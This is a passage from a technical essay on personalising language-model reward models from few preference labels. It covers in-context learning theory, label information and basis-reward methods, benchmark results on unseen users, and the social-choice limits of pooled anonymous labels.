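TabPFN-3's design also differs from the linear reader in a way that matters for Theorem 2. Its last stage compares the query with the labelled rows and predicts a probability by taking a weighted average of their labels, much like the single softmax layer described above. But it compares representations that earlier layers computed from the whole table, so it can treat rows as similar for the task even if their raw features differ.

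It is less clear that the model works by taking one gradient step per layer. The part of TabPFN-3 that learns from the labelled rows has 24 blocks of layers. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested a version with 23 of these blocks replaced, and its score fell by at most 0.009 on each of eight medical datasets. A version that skipped those 23 blocks lost up to 0.077. The trained network seems to need some processing there, but far less than 24 different steps.

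These benchmarks show that a transformer can learn many new classification rules from labels alone, without response times. They don't test preference labels, so they don't show how well TabPFN would predict Ruth's choices.

### What training teaches

A network that can represent logistic regression may still learn something else. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) includes a test on classification problems with 100 features and a linear rule. Fitting each problem separately gave 71.2% accuracy, while an in-context learner built on a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reached 63.4%. Transformers have done better in other tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often matched standard Bayesian methods on problems that included generalised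 linear models, the family to which logistic regression belongs. The transformers often stayed close to those methods when the test data differed from the training data.

Zhang and Cao also trained a single softmax layer to imitate one plain gradient step and proved that it converges to the step in their construction. Applying the trained layer repeatedly recovers the direction of theta for any user, even when the features come from a different distribution. However, the training users' parameters pointed in every direction with equal probability, and real training populations are rarely so varied.

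A network with enough capacity and enough labels can still fail if it was trained on too narrow a range of users. Suppose every training user likes brevity, with weights between 0.5 and 3, and a new user dislikes it, with a weight of -1. The new user picks the briefer response 27% of the time. The best possible predictor for the training users assigns zero probability to negative weights. Given unlimited labels from the new user, its estimate would converge to 0.5, the nearest weight in the training range, and it would predict 62%. Logistic regression on the same labels would recover the correct weight of -1.

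Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much task variety a transformer needs. They trained 10-layer transformers similar to GPT-2 on linear regression tasks, each with a hidden vector of 10 weights corresponding to theta. The model saw 50 examples and predicted a number rather than a choice. The training vectors all had length 1 and lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction.

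When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks from the same region and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including directions missing from training. Adding noise to the examples raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

The thresholds require training on nearly all directions. In 10 dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of it and more than 99% lie within 135 degrees. Training on the half within 90 degrees was not enough. If binary labels act like additional noise, learning from choices might require even more variety, but the experiment did not test this.

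On familiar tasks with few examples, specialised models trained on narrow regions beat ordinary least squares because their training had already narrowed the likely range of the weights. Goddard and colleagues point out that the best Bayesian predictor for a narrow region can't infer weights outside it, as in the brevity example. Their transformers generalised further than that predictor because they had not learned the training distribution perfectly.

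The arrangement of the training tasks may matter more than the share of directions they cover. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces, such as lines or planes within a larger space. It proves that enough diversity of this kind lets a learner handle tasks that had zero probability in training, and reports similar results with GPT-2. A network might therefore learn to handle most combinations of tastes without training on them, if the training population includes the right components.

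The number of training tasks also matters. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a linear-attention model that generalises only when the number of training tasks exceeds a threshold, and otherwise memorises them. For linear readers of binary labels, Rysmakhanov and colleagues calculate that, without a penalty, the best U is finite only if there are more than roughly 2d² training users, with one query from each. For the smaller LLaMA model, which has d = 4,096 features, that would be at least 33 million users. A penalty removes this requirement, but fitting such a large matrix still takes a lot of data.

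### Missing information or narrow training

Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 and a linear-attention model on simulated users from two clusters and tested them on users from a third. Both models became less accurate. Sun and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the labels, and argue that limited capacity can't be the cause because the larger model failed too. But both models learned from the same two clusters, so narrow training could explain both failures.

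The results also suggest that missing information isn't the whole explanation. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar kinds of users, but on the new cluster linear attention scored 78.3% and GPT-2 scored 69.4%. Linear attention is the simpler model and did better with the same kind of data, so the labels must have contained information that GPT-2 didn't use. GPT-2 may have fitted the two training clusters more closely.

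High accuracy on users like those in training doesn't show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar user's values from a few labels. If all the users in training belong to one of two clusters, a few labels may be enough to identify a user's cluster, and the model can fill in the rest from what it learned in training. The same number of labels might not be enough for someone outside both clusters.

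Per-user logistic regression would separate the explanations. For each new user, a researcher would fit it to exactly the labels the transformer received and use it to predict answers to the same queries. The regression should include a penalty whose strength is chosen using only the training users. This penalty is essential in Sun and colleagues' smallest test on real choices, which used four labels and five features, because some theta will almost always fit all four labels.

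If logistic regression did much better than GPT-2 on the new cluster, the labels would have contained enough information, and the problem would be the network or its training. Retraining GPT-2 on users with preferences of every direction and strength would show whether the network or the training was at fault. If logistic regression did equally badly, the next test would be to give it more labels. If its accuracy then kept improving, it probably had too few labels before. If its accuracy levelled off well below the best possible, that would suggest that the features or the Bradley-Terry model don't describe the users' choices.

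In the simulation, that last outcome is impossible as long as the comparisons vary in every direction, because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The only uncertainty is how close logistic regression would get to the best possible accuracy with the number of labels that GPT-2 received. Sun and colleagues' tables don't include this logistic regression baseline.

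## Learning a new user from few labels

Few people will label enough comparisons for a system to learn their reward function from scratch. Arena users average under three votes each, and participants in a feedback study might give ten or so. With so little data about a new user, a system must base its predictions mostly on what it learned about other people. How well this works depends on how informative each label is and on whether the new user's tastes are combinations of tastes that appeared in training.

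### How much one label reveals

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. Ten labels can therefore distinguish at most 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of user, even with perfect questions and noiseless answers. Predictable answers provide much less information. If a user's rewards for two responses differ by 6, the user picks the preferred one 99.8% of the time, and the label carries at most 0.025 bits.

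Noise also reduces how much a label reveals about the user. In the one-feature example behind Theorem 2, users' chances of picking the briefer response are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A new user's first label is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it carries one bit, but only 0.28 bits are information about the user's weight. The other 0.72 bits are noise, which would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew that weight exactly.

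For estimating a reward gap, the relevant measure is Fisher information, which for a Bradley-Terry label equals p(1 - p), where p is the chance of picking the second response. To see why, suppose a person makes the same choice n times. The share of choices that go to the second response has a standard error of sqrt(p(1 - p)/n). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 - p) times as much, so dividing by p(1 - p) converts an error in the share into an error in the gap:

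standard error of the gap = 1 / sqrt(n p(1 - p)).

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the preferred response | p(1 - p) | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

When the gap is large, the estimate depends on how often the person makes the rarer choice, and reaching a standard error of 0.5 requires about four such choices. With a gap of 6 and 89 labels, there is an 80% chance that the rarer choice never occurs, in which case the labels set no upper limit on the gap.

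This is often harmless, because gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 give nearly the same prediction, 99.6% and 99.8%. It matters when two strong preferences conflict, as they do for the user with theta = (6, 3), whose trade-offs between brevity and detail the linear reader got wrong. Measuring each of this user's weights separately with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,700 labels, nearly all for brevity. The same labels give a standard error of 1.1 for theta_1 - 2 theta_2, the balance between the two weights.

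The developer could do better by asking this user to choose between two responses, one of which has 1 more unit of brevity and 2 fewer units of detail. The gap in value is 6 - 2 × 3 = 0, so 16 labels measure the same balance with a standard error of 0.5. The estimate is more precise even though it uses a hundredth of the labels, because the user finds the choice close.

However, a developer has to know roughly where the user is indifferent between two responses before asking. A system can search for that point by adjusting each question to the previous answers, for example by asking for a larger sacrifice of detail each time the user accepts one. It also needs pairs of responses that differ by the right amounts, which are hard to produce on demand in text. Votes that people cast during ordinary use include such pairs only by chance.

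### The price of many features

A real reward model has thousands of features, and the number of labels needed grows with them. Yao and colleagues state the known result that with d features and n labels, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of order d/n, and no method can guarantee a better rate for every possible user. For logistic regression with many labels and gaps near zero, the average squared error is about 4d/n, so reaching a typical error of 0.5 takes 16 labels per feature. The smaller LLaMA model, with 4,096 features, would need about 65,000 labels from one person.

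A developer can do better if the person cares about only a few of the features. Yao and colleagues prove that when only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best possible rate is k log(d/k)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 4,096, k log(d/k) is about 60, compared with 4,096 in the general rate. The improvement is large, though not exactly 68-fold, because the constants in the two rates differ.

The method that reaches this rate has to try every possible set of k features, which is impractical. The usual substitute penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It achieves a rate of k log(d)/n as long as the relevant features are not too easily confused with combinations of the others. Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on the 2,048 features of a small Llama model, training only the final layer. They report an accuracy gain of at least 3%. With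 800 labels from one of their datasets, about 4.5% of the weights were nonzero.

Those labels were pooled from many people, so the experiment doesn't show that one person's tastes are sparse. They may not be, because a language model can spread a single quality across hundreds of its internal numbers. Someone who cares about only three qualities would then have a theta with hundreds of sizeable weights.

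### Borrowing structure from other users

Even if each quality is spread over many features, it may be spread in the same way for everyone. A system can then learn the pattern from other people's labels. It writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few basis rewards,

r_u(x, y) = w_1 b_1(x, y) + ... + w_K b_K(x, y),

where the scoring functions b_1, ..., b_K are the same for all users and the weights w_1, ..., w_K belong to user u. If the basis rewards are linear in the features, each user's theta is a weighted sum of K fixed vectors. A new user has to reveal only K numbers. At 16 labels per number, a basis of eight takes 128 labels instead of 65,000.

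Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early theoretical account of this approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their algorithm fits the shared representation and every training user's weights together by maximum likelihood. For a new user, it freezes the representation and fits only that user's weights.

Park and colleagues bound how far the language model falls short of the best one for the new user. The bound is the square root of a sum with two main terms. The first is the error in the shared representation, which is divided by the total number of labels from all training users and so becomes small when many people contribute. The second is the error in the new user's weights, which is roughly K/n, where n is the number of labels this user gives. Other people's data can't reduce this second term. Park and colleagues also prove that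 in the worst case every method loses at least a constant times sqrt(K/n), so halving this lower bound takes four times as many labels from the user. Strong preferences make the upper bound looser, because it grows as the smallest possible value of p(1 - p) falls.

The analysis assumes that each user's true reward is a weighted sum of the shared scores, and that the training users' weights vary in every direction. If everyone in training gave the same weight to formal tone, a model could not learn from their labels how to separate tone from whatever else they all liked.

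A coarser method from the same paper sorts users into groups and fits one reward model per group. A new user's labels then only need to identify their group, which takes at least three labels if there are eight equally likely groups. With fewer groups, each model has more labels to learn from but fits individual users less well.

### Ways to find a new user's weights

Several later systems also use a common basis and differ mainly in how they place a new user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) summarise three of them in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. LoRe learns basis rewards and user weights, then fits a new user's weights by gradient descent. PReF does much the same, but finds its initial basis by matrix factorisation and penalises large weights. PAL represents each user as an ideal point in a space of preferences.

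Variational reward factorisation (VRF) uses a trained network, called an encoder, instead of fitting each user's weights by gradient descent. For each of the user's labelled comparisons, the encoder estimates the user's position in a 64-dimensional space and gives a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. VRF then averages the estimates, weighting each by 1/variance. If one comparison puts a coordinate at 1 with variance 1, and another puts it at 3 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6 with variance 0.2. Each basis reward also has a position in the space, and the user puts more weight on basis rewards closer to their own position. VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 for the methods that use gradient descent.

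The combined variance depends only on the variances of the individual estimates, so two conflicting estimates reduce it as much as two similar ones with the same variances. VRF can therefore produce a low-variance estimate for a user whose labels conflict, unless the encoder has learned to assign those comparisons a high variance.

VPL, an older method, also uses a variational encoder, but feeds the user's estimated position directly into the reward model instead of converting it to weights on a basis.

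Meta-learning trains a model to adapt well. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to a basis of two reward functions, a method they call Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). Every user starts with the same weights on these functions. During training, MRM takes one gradient step on a tenth of a user's labels and measures how well the adjusted model predicts the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the basis rewards to improve those predictions, with extra emphasis on users it predicts badly. For an unseen user, MRM takes the same kind of step from the learned starting weights and leaves the basis rewards fixed. This step resembles the single gradient step of the linear reader in Theorem 2, but it starts from a typical user instead of from zero, and training shapes the features to suit it.

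### Values outside the basis

All these methods keep the basis fixed when a new user arrives, so they can represent only users whose rewards are combinations of the basis rewards. Suppose the training users differed in how much they liked brevity and formal tone, and the system learned one basis reward for each. A new user cares about neither, but citing sources adds 2 to their reward for a response. Given two equally brief and formal responses, only one of which cites sources, this user picks that one 88% of the time. Every combination of the two basis rewards scores the responses equally, so the system predicts 50%.

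More labels can't correct this, because they change only the weights. They may even make the system confidently wrong. If the responses with sources also tend to be more formal, the fitted weight on formality will rise, and the system will recommend formal responses that cite nothing. Given enough labels of the same kind, logistic regression on the full set of features would find the user's preference for sources, but this system needs a new basis reward, which means retraining the basis on data from people who care about sources.

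Some of these systems further restrict the reward functions users can have. In VRF, a user's weights on the basis rewards are positive and add up to 1, so their reward function is a weighted average of the basis rewards. If the basis rewards' weights on brevity range from -1 to 2, no user can have a weight of 3. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same restriction, with only two basis rewards in three of its four main datasets. In those three, the model describes each person by a single number, their position on the line between the two reward functions. MRM also has two basis rewards but doesn't restrict the weights this way. Even so, only the ratio and signs of its two weights affect which response scores higher.

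An encoder such as VPL's has no explicit basis, but the same limit applies. If no position in its space makes the reward model favour cited sources, no set of labels can produce that preference.

### Accuracy on unseen users

The three 2026 papers test their methods in much the same way. Labels from "seen" users train the shared parts of the model, and unseen users then contribute only a few labels each. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher, and the main baseline is a single Bradley-Terry reward model for all users.

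The datasets differ in how real the users are:

- **PRISM** contains ratings that people gave during conversations with language models. Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 users with about six conversations each, and set aside half of each user's data for testing.
- **Reddit TLDR** contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The tests use 40 annotators, who gave about 3,750 labels each, but allow only 50 labels per unseen user.
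- **Chatbot Arena** supplies 38 real users who voted often.
- **PersonalLLM** has simulated users, who choose according to weighted mixtures of existing reward models.
- **HelpSteer2** has simulated users too, but their choices come from weighted human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

Accuracies in the table are percentages, with seen users first and unseen users second.

| Method | Dataset | Labels per user | Shared model | Personal model | Gain for unseen users |
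|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.3 / 64.2 | 64.8 / 64.9 | 0.7 |
| MRM | Reddit TLDR | 100 / 50 | 67.8 / 67.8 | 68.7 / 69.0 | 1.2 |
| MRM | Reddit TLDR | 150 / 50 | 68.1 / 68.2 | 69.0 / 69.5 | 1.3 |
| VRF | PRISM | 9 / 10 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 62.1 / 61.6 | 1.4 |
| VRF | Reddit TLDR | 150 / 50 | 61.5 / 60.4 | 63.3 / 62.4 | 2.0 |
| VRF | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 45 / 9 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 95.6 / 95.1 | 4.6 |
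| PerSPL | Reddit TLDR | 100 / 50 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 70.7 / 70.1 | 5.8 |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 25 / 12 | 80.3 / 78.1 | 83.0 / 81.0 | 2.9 |
| PerSPL | HelpSteer2 | 50 / 10 | 63.0 / 63.2 | 71.6 / 71.2 | 8.0 |
| PerSPL | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 45 / 9 | 81.7 / 81.8 | 93.1 / 92.6 | 10.8 |

The gains depend heavily on the quality of the shared model. On Reddit TLDR, the shared model in the PerSPL paper scored 64.3% for unseen users, while Cai and colleagues' shared model scored 67.8% in a very similar set-up. PerSPL's gain over that stronger model would be 2.3 points instead of 5.8. On HelpSteer2, an off-the-shelf reward model with no further training scored 67.4%, higher than the shared model that Xu and colleagues trained. Using the off-the-shelf model as the baseline would cut the 8-point gain by more than half.

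The MRM rows use features from the same version of the Skywork reward model as most of the competing methods. With features from a newer version, MRM reaches higher accuracy on unseen users, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit TLDR with 100 labels per seen user, but part of that improvement comes from the better features.

Most other methods gained even less. In the PRISM test by Cai and colleagues, six earlier personalised systems scored between 61.4% and 64.5% on unseen users, and only one of them beat the shared model's 64.2%. Personalisation can also lower scores on unseen users. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% on seen users but only 81.1% on unseen ones, over 9 points below a shared model that did not use their labels.

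VRF's gains on PersonalLLM grow with the diversity of the simulated users, from 1.8 points to 3.7 and then 4.6, as they should for a method that learns individual tastes. But in the most diverse setting, nearly every simulated user copies just one of ten reward models, so there are in effect ten kinds of user, and all ten appear in training. Four noiseless labels could in principle be enough to tell them apart, so this test can't show whether VRF would learn a taste that was absent from training.

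Results on PRISM suggest that the shared part of the model plays a large role. VRF's lead over its closest competitor, PAL, was largest, at 1.9%, when each unseen user supplied a single label. One label reveals very little about a person, so most of that lead probably comes from better predictions about people in general. VRF also uses 12 basis rewards on PRISM, so it must set 11 free weights from about 10 labels, which is possible only if the encoder relies mostly on what it learned in training.

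VRF also makes its probabilities less extreme when the basis rewards disagree about a comparison. On PRISM, this and the other changes cut the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. On Reddit TLDR with 150 labels, however, the difference rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2.

PerSPL supplements a person's labels with a large pool of unlabelled responses. It uses the labels to learn the score above which that person is likely to choose a response, predicts which responses in the pool they would like, and trains on the confident predictions. This requires scores to be comparable across prompts, but the labels don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. PerSPL sets that level by convention, pulling the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

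The guesses contain no new information about the person, since the system derives them from labels it already has. They might still improve the shared basis. For unseen users, adding the guesses changed accuracy by 0.0 to 0.6 points in four tests, and the margin of error excluded zero in only one. Most of PerSPL's advantage for new users therefore comes from the labelled comparisons and the shared basis.

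Some of these figures are less certain than they look because the test sets are small. PerSPL's overall gain of 2.8 points over the shared model on Chatbot Arena amounts to roughly 16 of 571 test comparisons. All five training runs are tested on those same comparisons, so they don't show whether other users would benefit.

The same problem affects claims about the worst-served users. Cai and colleagues report that MRM's accuracy for the worst-served 10% of unseen PRISM users is 37.9%, and that earlier methods do worse. They attribute these low scores to diverse or unusual preferences. But in the version of PRISM that Lee and colleagues use, an unseen user has about nine test comparisons. If a model were 65% accurate for every user, the lowest-scoring 10% would still average about 37% by chance, with nine comparisons each.

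### When thirty labels are enough

Researchers at Cambridge and Cohere found a much larger benefit with simulated users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave several methods 30, 100 or 300 labels from each new PersonalLLM user. GPO, a meta-learned transformer that reads a user's labelled comparisons in context, performed best.

| Method | 30 labels | 100 labels | 300 labels |
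|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar training user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Separate model trained on the user's full data | 85% | 85% | 85% |

With 30 binary labels, GPO came within 2 points of a model trained on all of the user's data. It adapted in context to unseen users from their choices alone, contrary to Sun and colleagues' claim. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulated users never contradict themselves and all come from the same small family of reward models.

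GPO did barely better than chance on another dataset, P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. After training on 50,000 samples, it predicted the choices of users in its training data with 51% accuracy. A model that learns a separate list of numbers for each user reached 86% with the same amount of data, so the labels must have contained information that GPO failed to use.

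An average can also obscure which users benefit. One of the eight main PersonalLLM users agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than chance, while a separate model reached 71%.

### Noise, agreement and small gains

When people's labels are noisy and people mostly agree, gains on real data can be as small as one or two points even if unlimited labels would determine everyone's reward function exactly. Such small gains therefore don't show that preference labels contain little information about individuals, although they are sometimes interpreted that way.

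Suppose every comparison has a reward gap of 1 in one direction or the other, and each user disagrees with the majority on 10% of comparisons. A perfect model of each person would predict 73% of choices, because the rest are noise. A perfect shared model would be right 73% of the time where the user agrees with the majority and 27% of the time where they disagree, an average of 68.5%. Personalisation could therefore add at most 4.6 points, and a system with ten labels per user would achieve only part of that gain.

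Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. They studied the five Reddit TLDR annotators with the most labels and found that each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Still, the reward models in all these papers score about 70% or less on Reddit TLDR, so many of their errors probably concern preferences that annotators share. A better shared model might help these users more than personalisation would.

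Weak features can also limit the gains from more labels. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of labels per unseen user from 10 to 50 on a more diverse version of HelpSteer2, average accuracy across seen and unseen users rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. The simulated users apply their weights without error, so inconsistent labeling can't explain the small gain. It is probably small partly because the model can't infer from the text how human raters scored each response, and knowing a user's exact weights wouldn't solve that.

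Larger gains would not prove that a few labels are enough for every user either. Each benchmark draws its unseen users from the same population as its seen ones, so it rarely includes users whose values the basis cannot represent. A gain over the shared model may also come from a better basis or starting point rather than from the new user's labels. Testing the same personalised model on unseen users without their labels would show how much the labels contribute.

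Collecting many labels from the same people is another way to find out what limits accuracy, and Dong and colleagues did this with the five Reddit TLDR annotators. With 1,000 training samples, the model with a separate list of numbers for each person scored 57%, 2 points below the shared model. With 10,000 samples it scored 66%, 6 points above, and with 35,000 it scored 68%, 4 points above. Binary labels from real people did contain usable information about individual tastes, but in this experiment it took thousands of labels per person to improve on the shared model.

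## What pooled anonymous labels hide

Most preference datasets contain a few labels from each of many people, often with no record of which labels came from the same person. Pooled anonymous labels show only how often people as a whole choose one response over another. Two populations that want different things can produce the same rates, in which case no learner can distinguish them, however many labels it receives.

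### Two towns with the same votes

Suppose a developer wants one default response for a whole town and would like it to be the one with the higher average reward. In the first town, 31.7% of people have a reward gap of 6 in favour of the second response, and everyone else has a gap of -1. The second response's share of the votes is

0.317 × sigma(6) + 0.683 × sigma(-1) = 0.50.

The average gap is 0.317 × 6 - 0.683 × 1 = 1.22, so the second response is the better default. In another town, each person's gap has the opposite sign.

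| Town | Reward gaps | Votes for the second response | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 for 31.7%, -1 for the rest | 50% | 1.22 |
| Mirror image | -6 for 31.7%, 1 for the rest | 50% | -1.22 |
| Indifferent | 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 |

Everyone in these towns follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same noise, so enough labels from any one person would reveal that person's gap, but pooling the labels removes this information. A gap of 6 raises a person's chance of voting for the second response about 50 percentage points above even, and a gap of 1 raises it 23 points, so someone who cares six times as much has only about twice the influence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the general problem that populations with identical win rates can differ in total welfare because the curve from gaps to choices isn't straight.

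The resulting error has no upper limit. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people have a gap of 1 and the other 30% have a large negative gap. People with a gap of 1 vote for the second response 73% of the time, so that response gets at least 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of the votes however strongly the minority feels. If the minority's gap is -10, the average gap is -2.3, which favors the first response, but standard training still picks the second.

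Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, even with only two responses and two types of user. One of their proofs keeps the average reward gap fixed while making more of the population indifferent. If everyone has a gap of 1 in favor of the second response, it gets 73% of the votes. If 1% have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but the share is 50.5%. Making still more people indifferent brings the share arbitrarily close to 50%, so no fixed number of labels is enough for every population with that average. The mirror-image towns are a stronger case, because even unlimited votes on that comparison can't distinguish them.

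Labels support few targets other than the average. One person's labels don't determine the zero point of that person's rewards, so they can't show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where those zero points lie. This rules out, for example, choosing the response that is best for the least satisfied type.

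### How standard training combines people

Even if each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices of users with different rewards usually do not. Suppose three equally common types of user give responses A, B and C rewards of (6, 3, 0), (0, 6, 3) and (3, 0, 6). In the pooled labels, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 64% of the votes. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

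The mismatch can also be too small to notice. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two users who rank three responses in the same order, with rewards of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Based on the other two comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model would put the odds of choosing the third response over the first at 11.3, while the true odds are 11.0. According to Aiyer and Shao, Pukdee and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when a mixture of users fits the model.

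Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the model doesn't fit the labels, standard training with unlimited labels and randomly paired responses ranks responses by Borda count. Here, a response's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the alternatives. At the best fit, each response's average predicted share equals its actual one. Raising a response's score raises all its predicted shares, so a response with a larger average share must have a higher score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses in the same way.

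Their example of a bad result involves three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary.

| Summary | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Reward for type C | Average reward | Average share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary gets the highest fitted score, although it has the lowest average reward and nobody strongly wants it. Types A and B each prefer it to the summary they like least, and type C mildly prefers it to both others. The fitted scores differ by only 0.013, so a language model held close to its starting point would barely change, but a developer who chose the summary with the highest score would give everyone medium summaries.

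Votes this close are easy to manipulate. Type B annotators normally vote for the short summary 95% of the time against the medium one and 98% against the long one. If they always voted for it instead, the short summary would come first with 50.9%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer compares. Take two equally common types with rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for three responses. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards from the answers of different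 political groups. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

### How much a default can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves, in the worst population. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses between two responses with probability sigma(beta × difference in utility), so beta is the largest possible reward gap. If each person gives one label and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

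(beta/2) × (1 + exp(-beta)) / (1 - exp(-beta)).

This is 1.08 for beta = 1, 1.66 for beta = 3 and 3.01 for beta = 6. The expression equals half of beta / tanh(beta/2), the same function that made the linear reader fail in Theorem 2. A better learner could undo the curve for each user in that case, but no learner can undo it here because pooling has already averaged over users.

The proof uses a population that splits evenly on every comparison. Suppose beta is 6 and 2.9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The labels are then coin flips and don't show which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.029, about three times the others' 0.0097. With many responses, any method will almost certainly pick one of the others.

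With two or more labels per person, an elaborate method might find the special response from the pattern of each person's choices. The bound still applies to RLHF and other methods that rarely pick a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes, and its distortion matches the lower bound exactly. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its distortion is at least roughly beta when beta is large, and Gölz and colleagues' upper bound is the square of the expression above, or 9.1 for beta = 6. With such a limit, distortion can grow exponentially in beta, because the reward model may rank two responses wrongly while fitting more common comparisons, and the limit may leave only those two to choose from.

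Knowing something about the users can help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) learn a policy that can respond differently to different groups, such as people with certain account settings. With one comparison per user, their method matches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. If group membership is unrelated to tastes, the worst-case bound does not improve. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to choose it, distortion for that group approaches 1.

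### When small differences reveal the average

These impossibility results allow people to have any rewards for a fixed list of responses. In the linear model, a person must have similar rewards for similar responses, and it is then possible to learn the average reward from pooled labels.

Suppose only brevity matters, and the gaps in the first town are for a response 1 unit briefer. For a response 0.1 units briefer, the gaps are 0.6 and -0.1, and it gets 52.9% of the votes, compared with 47.1% in the mirror-image town. For small gaps, sigma(t) is nearly the straight line 1/2 + t/4, so the pooled share is nearly 1/2 plus a quarter of the average gap. Aouad and colleagues therefore assume that feature differences vary continuously in every direction around zero. They cite a 2012 result on consumer choice by Fox and colleagues that this makes the average theta identifiable.

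Learning the average in this way takes many labels. Putting the first town's share two standard errors above one half takes about 1,200 labels if the difference is 0.1 units, and more than 100,000 if it is 0.01 units. A real reward model also has thousands of features.

The method also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula where the evidence for it is weakest. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that people choose consistently when one option has no drawbacks, even if its advantage is small. In that case, nearly all of the 31.7% who like brevity would choose a slightly briefer but otherwise identical response, and nearly all of the rest would reject it. The vote would then measure only how many people like brevity, not how strong their preferences are.

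### Why a third response helps

Deciding whether to personalise requires knowing the distribution of theta across the population, not only its average. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one binary label per person can't determine this distribution, even with infinitely many people.

The counterexample generalises the town of Ruths and Omars. If half the population has the parameter theta and half has -theta, every comparison splits evenly, whatever theta is. The average parameter is zero in all these populations, so the example is compatible with the result that small differences reveal the average.

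Ruth and Omar now each pick a favourite from three responses, the earlier short and long ones and a new medium one with features (0.5, 0.5). In the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

| Town | Votes for either response in any pair | Picks the medium response out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33% |
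| Half Ruths, half Omars | 50% | 31% |
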